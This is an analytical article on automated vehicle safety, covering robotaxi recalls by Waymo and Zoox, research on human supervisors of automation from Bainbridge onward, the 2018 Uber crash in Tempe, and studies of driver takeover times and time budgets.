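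Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. According to its filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. The first fault requires better detection, and the second requires different priorities. Waymo's flood recall in May also involved an inadequate response to a hazard the car had recognised. On faster roads, the car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

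The June update dealt with both faults and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, as in the calculation above. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. All six Phoenix entries were into planned zones, so a rule check on an up-to-date map could in principle have caught them.

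Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. According to Rivers's summary, the company's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

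California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out an incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates it to 5 November, the day before the traffic break. Either two groups of three cars entered closures within a week, or this is the event that the recall filing dates to 9 November. If it happened on 5 November, it would not be evidence against the 6 November update.

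On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the US 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the DMV has set no timetable.

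The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo announced that it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas with freeway service as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continues to offer rides on surface streets and to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

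On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which together with the pause cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall has no final remedy yet, and for now the cars stay off freeways. This replaces a hard recognition problem with an easy check, because maps reliably show which roads are freeways. However, it shrinks the operational design domain.

The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The car needed to retain the instruction after the officer was out of view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

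### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo replied that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents". Eleven events without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because even if one in ten such events led to a collision, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none in eleven.

Waymo's overall record is much stronger evidence. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. By June 2026, when the figures end, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it lists. Waymo says the first reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

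*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and compares them with human benchmarks for the same vehicle types, road types and locations. But an earlier version of Waymo's safety page described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so Waymo's crash record is a poor guide to how safe its cars are on freeways. Crash counts also leave out cars that drive through a closed lane without hitting anything.

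A system can have a low crash rate and still have repeated trouble with closures. Most miles are routine, so it can do much better than people on those while handling a rare situation badly.

### A fire scene without cones

On 20 June 2026, an empty vehicle belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Unlike the lanes that Waymo's cars entered, which road crews had marked with cones, this scene had no cones when the vehicle arrived. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. Firefighters or other responders put out cones only after that, blocking two of the three lanes. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). TNW's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las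 Vegas.

Smoke hides objects from sensors, and it is also a sign that firefighters or hoses may be behind it. Software that treated smoke only as poor visibility might slow down and keep going when staying out would be safer.

Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records. It recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles and released an update on 15 July to improve how they detect and respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA considered the problem wider than one company. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of automated vehicles that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). TNW reports that he saw "a clear pattern" that included failures to recognise smoke, flares and flashing lights, and that he demanded fixes by the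 end of July.

Until its update was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. These measures work only after the company learns where a fire is, and a vehicle may reach a new fire before then.

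## What happens to a person who only supervises

A person supervising an automated system may catch a change in conditions that the software misses. Drivers of Level 2 cars, airline pilots, plant operators and test drivers all spend much of their time supervising. This requires different things of them than controlling the machine does, and supervising for long can leave them less able to take control.

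### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, is mainly about process plants where machines handled normal operation and people had to take over in abnormal conditions. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

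Manual skill decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and it settles quickly. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

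Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. People acquire this knowledge mainly by acting and seeing the result. Many operators in 1983 had run plants by hand before automation arrived, and Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

Even an expert has to build up knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this and must make the first decisions on very little information.

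Citing laboratory research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, as one did at Texas City. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

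Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The supervisor cannot redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. If a plant needs manual intervention once a week, its operators get about 50 chances a year to practise on real problems. If better automation cuts interventions to one every five years, some operators will work for years before they meet their first real problem, and all their practice until then has to come from training.

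Bainbridge's paper has been very influential. In a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing it. But Bainbridge reported no new experiments, and some parts of the argument have stronger evidence than others.

### Which skills fade

In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

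This supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more than her claim about manual skill. But the researchers tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they could not measure how much skill or knowledge anyone had lost. Airline pilots also fly most take-offs and many landings by hand, so they get more practice than someone whose car does nearly all the driving.

A driver who looks up from a book has seconds to do the same kind of work for which plant operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes. However, the operators' figure describes their working habits and does not measure how long people need, and a motorway is much simpler than a refinery.

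### Watching for something that rarely happens

The research on attention that Bainbridge cited began with radar operators in the Second World War, who sometimes missed faint signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and 12 times in each half hour it made a step of double length. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each later half hour.

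Bainbridge's wording is therefore too strong. People's attention declined within half an hour, but they still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after that. However, the signals came 24 times an hour, far more often than a good autopilot fails, and people tend to miss more when signals are rarer.

Supervisors also tend to check automation less once it has worked well for a while, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels while an automated system monitored engine gauges for faults. The system missed some faults, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it kept switching between high and low. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught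 most of the faults.

Those participants could evidently see the faults when they looked, so they missed them mainly because their attention was elsewhere. Checking a reliable system rarely is partly reasonable, since each check is unlikely to find anything and takes time from other work. A supervisor with something else to do, such as reading messages on a phone, is therefore likely to perform much worse than one with nothing else to do.

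### Out of the loop

Controlling a system can help a person notice when it fails. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. Someone who is steering can feel when the machine stops responding as expected, but a supervisor can only watch the displays.

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how people perform after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car. Some decided alone, some left every decision to a computer program, and the rest shared the work with the program in different ways. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone. Participants who had used full automation were slower to make their first decision. They knew the facts of the situation about as well as the others but were worse at understanding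 what the facts meant. The sessions were too short for skills to decay, so they were probably slower because they had lost track of the task.

Many later experiments compared different degrees of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect more automation to improve performance while it works but make things worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The same group had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 18 experiments.

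For each experiment they ranked the conditions twice, once by how much was automated and once by how well people performed. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
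| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is well supported, but the harm after a breakdown is less certain. The p-value for the harm, the probability of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect, was 0.03, but the test counted only results in the predicted direction. A test that counted both directions would have given about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

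The group also reported that the harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a tau of −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments also used students performing simplified tasks, so trained professionals might not show the same pattern. If the finding holds, designers could let the machine diagnose and leave the choice to a person.

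### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction that operators become less aware of the situation as automation increases. Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, by hand and with three degrees of computer assistance. Their awareness rose with more automation, and the amount of automation had no detectable effect on how they handled failures.

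In an earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that laboratory results would carry over to complex systems. In their view, these systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour emerges from interacting parts in ways that experiments on simple tasks cannot predict.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The computer assistance itself kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails.
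- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were, which a well-trained operator may know without knowing their current values.
- Operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine operation and failures.

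The objection about the small number of crews is serious. If more automation changed performance by half a standard deviation, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. All the scenarios also involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another.

The objection about the valve is correct, but it narrows the dispute less than it might seem to, because many abnormal conditions in real plants start with broken equipment while the automation keeps working. Designers need to know whether assistance helps then. The experiment gives some evidence that it does no great harm in such cases, but little evidence about what crews do when the assistance is wrong or disappears.

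In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. The prediction has reasonable support from simple tasks, but the size of the predicted effect among expert crews is unknown. A good experiment would test many more than eight crews and have the assistance give each crew a single wrong instruction without warning.

### Silent failures on the road

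A silent failure is the hardest case for a supervisor. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test of such a failure that the German vehicle inspection company ran with the Technical University of Dresden. They recruited 49 people with no experience of highly automated cars for a 40-minute drive on a test track. A safety driver in the passenger seat steered with a joystick hidden behind a partition, but the participants believed the car was driving itself at Level 3, and they read or answered emails, as that level allows.

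After several uneventful laps, the car prompted each participant to take over, either for no apparent reason or with a message about a faulty sensor. A few minutes later, it drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

None of the 49 participants took control both safely and in time, so the true success rate in these conditions is probably below about 6%. Six took over a little late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane. Another 40 took over too late or did not react at all. DEKRA does not account for the remaining three.

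The earlier takeover request had made participants more watchful. The share of time they spent looking at the road and the driving displays rose from 35% to about 44% after a false alarm, but this was still not enough to catch a slow drift. Most participants did respond to the announced requests, taking about five seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel.

The setting probably made people less careful than they would be on a public road. They were on a closed track with a DEKRA employee beside them, and many did not see the drift as dangerous. Still, the result suggests that the occupant is unlikely to notice a silent failure in time, and at Level 3 nobody has a duty to look for one.

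Drivers supervising a Level 2 system may fail to act in time even when they are watching the road, according to a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars. On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large bag ahead, and the system did not respond. Of 76 drivers who had been told about the system's limits or reminded to supervise, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected their car to deal with the object and did not realise in time that they had to act.

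A lapse in vigilance alone does not easily explain this result, since the drivers were looking at the hazard. Complacency fits better, specifically a false belief about what the car would do, encouraged by its half hour of faultless driving.

Evidence from ordinary driving is less consistent. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study, used video of people driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot and found behaviour that suggested complacency and too much trust. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, while others did not.

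### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automation, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the software made of the pedestrian | What it planned or did |
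|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternately | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Kept going |
| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
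| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never recognized that she was walking across the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict where she was going. It treated any object it could not identify as stationary.

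A rough calculation from NTSB's data suggests that the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly and braked at once when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres from her. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

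Uber delayed the car's braking for one second because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, Uber's design called for an alert and gentle slowing, and did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of the impact.

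Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

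The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

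Complacency explains her inattention better than a decline in attention over half an hour of watching does. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She had put the phone in place before the drive, and her longest look down, at 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she entered public roads. She could also respond quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

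The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car, and it rarely checked its recordings of what operators were doing. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

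The order in which NTSB assigned blame is open to question, because NTSB itself called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber could therefore have expected some of its operators to stop watching, yet it relied mainly on an operator's attention to guard against a hazard that its software was not designed to recognise.

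## How long a takeover takes and how much time to allow

The time budget must be long enough for a driver who was reading to bring the car under stable control, but most published takeover times are measured only up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, or earlier.

### Where researchers stop the clock

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 papers on takeovers from Level 3 automation. Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they end the measurement at different events.

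| Stage | Event that stops the clock | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The eyes leave the other task | 3 |
| Look up | The eyes settle on the road | 6 |
| Hands and feet ready | A hand reaches the wheel or a foot reaches the pedal | 14 |
| Understand | The driver first glances at a side mirror | 3 |
| First deliberate input | Steering or braking crosses a threshold | 25 |
| Stable control | The driver finishes changing lanes | 3 |

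The mirror glance is only an indirect sign of understanding, which can't be observed directly. Thirty papers measure how long the driver takes to switch the automation off, more than for any other stage in the table. A driver who can do this by pressing a button can do it before she has understood anything.

Researchers who time the first deliberate input also disagree about what counts as one. Cao and colleagues list ten definitions, with steering thresholds from a quarter of a degree to 10 degrees. If a driver turns the wheel at 10 degrees per second, the highest threshold gives a takeover time almost a second longer than the lowest. A very low threshold may also count a hand brushing the wheel as deliberate input.

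McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, describe physical, visual and mental preparation as running in parallel, so the slowest determines when the driver is ready:

time until ready = the longer of (time to free hands and feet) and (time to look and understand).

Their example is a driver who is eating. She may decide what to do before she has found somewhere to put her food. If she needs 4 s to put it down and 2.5 s to understand the traffic, a display that helps her understand the traffic faster will not make her take over any sooner.

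Studies disagree about what slows drivers down partly because they time different parts of the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because that movement is largely a reflex. A study that times hands on the wheel may therefore find that heavy traffic makes no difference, without contradicting one that times the first deliberate input and finds that it does.

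### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s, according to the review by Liang and colleagues.

The extremes mostly reflect what researchers asked people to do. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, participants took an average of 0.87 s to brake for a bright red stop sign. The average of nearly 20 s comes from an experiment in which the takeover request counted down from 60 s, so participants had no reason to hurry. A long takeover time can mean that the driver could not respond sooner or chose not to, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

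In experiments, average takeover times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the takeover request included sound or vibration, and when participants had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times were longer when people were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Because practice shortens takeover times, the averages may understate how long a car owner would take. Many experiments put each participant through several takeovers in an hour, while an owner may go weeks without a request.

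Traffic also matters. In an experiment that Körber and colleagues published in 2016, drivers had a time budget of 7 s. The review by Liang and colleagues gives these average takeover times in seconds:

| Traffic (vehicles per km of lane) | Younger, no other task | Younger, phone conversation | Older, no other task | Older, phone conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (up to 10) | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
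| Medium (10 to 20) | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy (20 or more) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to medium traffic added about 0.8 s to the takeover time, but heavy traffic added little more. The phone conversation added only about 0.15 s on average, and older drivers were no slower than younger ones.

Most experiments place an obstacle ahead, which gives the driver a deadline. Many real takeovers will have no such deadline, for instance when the car is about to leave the motorway. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis based partly on work with Stanton, measured how long people take when they can choose the moment. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator heard "please resume control" every 30 to 45 seconds of automated driving and were told to comply only when they felt safe. The median time was 4.57 s when they had nothing else to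 do and 6.06 s when they were reading a magazine. The longest takeover, 25.75 s, was by a driver who was not reading.

Eriksson then repeated the test on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla on Autopilot. Their median takeover time was 3.08 s, about 1.5 s faster than in the simulator, and the longest takeover took 15.41 s. Real danger may have made the drivers quicker, but so may other differences between the tests. The Tesla drivers had extra training, had to supervise the car, and could switch Autopilot off with a lever or the brake, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen.

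The correlation of 0.97 between the road and simulator times is weak evidence for Eriksson's claim that simulators are realistic enough for this research. Eriksson sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and sorting makes almost any two lists correlate strongly.

The shortest takeover times come from companies testing automated cars on public roads. Eriksson cites an average of 0.84 s for Google's professional test drivers, over 272 events. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. From these data, Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 s. They attribute the gap between this and 2.72 s to the difference between real cars and simulators.

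The difference in drivers is a more likely explanation, because test drivers watch the road while many simulator participants are reading or playing a game. Participants dealing with emails in DEKRA's experiment took about 5 s just to put their hands on the wheel. A manufacturer that based its time budget on test drivers' takeover times would give its customers far too little time.

### From an average to a time budget

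A time budget has to protect the slowest drivers, but an average takeover time gives little information about them. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 2019 meta-analysis used averages, so some individuals may have taken much longer. They add, "Collisions are outliers in the TOT [takeover time] distribution."

Takeover times are skewed, with many values near 2 or 3 s and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a simple way to describe this. With a median of 2.5 s and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm,

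mean = 2.5 × e^(0.5² ÷ 2) ≈ 2.8 s

99th percentile = 2.5 × e^(2.33 × 0.5) ≈ 8.0 s.

These values are realistic. The mean is close to the 2.72 s in the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.48 on the log scale if the times are lognormal.

To find how many drivers miss a time budget of B seconds, calculate

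z = ln(B ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.5

and look up the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its centre. For 7 s, z is 2.06 and about 2% of drivers miss the budget. For 10 s, the limit that Ji Xuehong reads into China's new standard, z is 2.77 and about 0.3% miss it. If a fleet issued 100,000 requests a day, that would still be almost 300 missed takeovers every day.

Allowing more time for a takeover also requires more distance. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 210 m in 7 s and 300 m in 10 s. It can give 10 s of warning about a closed lane only if it detects the closure from at least 300 m away or has it on a map.

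The driver also needs enough road left to stop. If she first brakes after 6.9 s of a 7 s budget, she is 3 m from the obstacle. If the car holds 30 m/s until she brakes, the deceleration she needs in order to stop is

speed² ÷ (2 × distance left).

| Takeover time | Deceleration needed, 7 s budget | Deceleration needed, 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
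| 5 s | 7.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 6 s | 15 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |

A car with ordinary tyres can brake at roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road. On that assumption, about 8% of drivers given 7 s to take over could not stop in time, four times as many as fail to take over within that time. With 10 s, the share who could not stop falls to about 1%. Some of these drivers could steer around the obstacle if the next lane were free, and a car that slows down while waiting for the driver to take over gives everyone more time.

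The tail is hard to measure, partly because many of the studies in the meta-analysis had only about 20 participants. If 2% of drivers need more than 7 s, a study of that size will include none of them about two times in three. The real tail may also be longer than a lognormal curve suggests. Such a curve, fitted to the middle half of Eriksson's unhurried simulator takeovers, puts the chance of a 25.75 s takeover at practically zero, yet one in roughly 300 took that long. That driver had no deadline, but a driver who has fallen asleep or does not understand the request might take just as long even with a deadline.

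### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

Cao and colleagues also counted the ways in which researchers measure the quality of a takeover. The most common, in 19 papers, is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which shows how much it weaves. Seventeen papers use the minimum time to collision. At any moment, time to collision is

gap to the obstacle ÷ closing speed,

so a car travelling at 30 m/s has 2 s left when it is 60 m from a stationary lorry. Researchers record the lowest value during the manoeuvre. Only seven papers count collisions, which are usually too rare in small experiments for a useful comparison.

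The measures can conflict. Braking hard at once keeps the minimum time to collision high, but it is uncomfortable and may cause a rear-end collision. A driver who glances at the mirror and then changes lanes smoothly may have a shorter minimum time to collision and still have handled the situation better.

Drivers who have little time to take over tend to handle the car more roughly. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Roche and Brandenburg in which people braked harder when the time budget was shorter. In an early study described by Eriksson, Damböck and colleagues tested budgets of 4, 6 and 8 s, and participants given 8 s did not differ significantly from people who had been driving manually. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, longer budgets bring steadier control and fewer accidents, but beyond a certain point extra time stops helping.

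What drivers do before a takeover can affect how well they drive afterwards, even if it does not affect how quickly they take over. In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, tasks that involved holding something influenced takeover time, while other tasks, fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation influenced how well people drove afterwards. A drunk driver may therefore take the wheel as promptly as a sober one but drive worse, and a system that checked only takeover time would not detect this.

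*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined both the speed and the quality of takeovers. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over in nine scenarios, which combined three traffic densities with three versions of a memory task. Each takeover request came 7 s before the car would have hit a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. The study yielded 466 usable takeovers.

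The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure drivers' situation awareness (how alert they were and how well they understood what was around them) and spare capacity (their ability to handle the task minus its demands). They trained a model to predict each outcome from drivers' characteristics, such as age and experience, and then checked how much adding either measure reduced its error.

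| Outcome | Error after adding situation awareness | Error after adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 10% lower | No significant change |
| Time to press the button for manual driving | 9% lower | No significant change |
| Takeover time | 6% lower | 12% lower |
| Largest steering angle | No significant change | 10% lower |
| Hardest braking | No significant change | 13% lower |
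| Minimum time to collision | No significant change | No significant change |

Drivers with more situation awareness looked up and pressed the button sooner, while drivers with more spare capacity took over sooner and steered and braked less abruptly. The choice of stage also matters because researchers who timed only the button press would have concluded that awareness was the important factor.

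The result for spare capacity is uncertain because drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. Someone who has just braked violently is likely to rate the task as hard, so the rough takeover may have caused the low rating of spare capacity. Neither awareness nor spare capacity improved the prediction of minimum time to collision, the outcome in the table most closely tied to crashing, so the study does not show that more of either would prevent collisions.

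Other evidence on awareness is mixed. The same paper cites studies in which more aware drivers took over more safely. It also cites a study by Agrawal and Peeta in which awareness beforehand had no significant effect on takeover quality, but mental stress reduced it.

### Fixed time budgets

Researchers commonly test a time budget of 7 s. The review by Liang and colleagues lists 11 studies whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 s. For ten of these studies, they subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget and called the remainder the takeover buffer. The buffer averaged 6.0 s, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 s. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

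This inference is weak because in eight of the 11 studies the recommended time budget was the longest one tested or longer. Two of those eight tested only one budget. The average buffer therefore depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested, and some might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets.

Researchers also disagree about what the extra time is for. Wan and Wu tried time budgets from 3 to 60 s and considered 10 s acceptable, because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. The older people Yin and Pan asked preferred a budget of 45 s to one of 15 s.

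Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time allowed increases. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. They do better with more time, until the extra time becomes a nuisance and outcomes slowly decline. If the driver can see nothing wrong when an early request comes, it may look like a false alarm and she may ignore it. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that 7 s was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

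The review presents this curve as a hypothesis and does not fit it to data. Its "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and according to the review, safety should stay high even when the time budget is too long. Most of the decline comes from annoyed drivers or delayed traffic. The best time budget therefore depends on how much weight comfort gets, which no experiment can settle. The danger that drivers will ignore requests is a safety argument against very long budgets, but telling drivers why they have to take over and how long they have might be an easier fix.

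The paper proposes testing the curve in simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long, scored on both driving and drivers' opinions. Reporting the safety scores separately would be more useful, since a combined score could hide a rise in crashes if comfort improved.

### Adapting the budget to the driver

Because drivers and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues recommend an adaptive budget:

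time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

A car might predict that a driver who is watching the road needs 2 s to take over and that one who is typing needs 4 s. With a buffer of 4 s, it would warn the first driver 6 s ahead and the second 8 s ahead. The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In one study that tried buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, 4 s was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

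A car has to predict the takeover time before it issues the request, which is harder than explaining a takeover afterwards. In the 2025 simulator study by Liang and colleagues, the best model's predictions were wrong by 0.9 s on average. Even that model used information a car would not have in advance, such as how soon the driver checked the mirror after the request and how the driver rated the takeover once it was over. The average error is also a poor guide to how well the model predicts for the one driver in 50 who needs more than 7 s.

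*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025), which covers 143 papers, finds no consensus on how non-driving tasks affect takeover time and conflicting results on the effect of gender. Most prediction models are trained on simulator data and may not work well on real roads.

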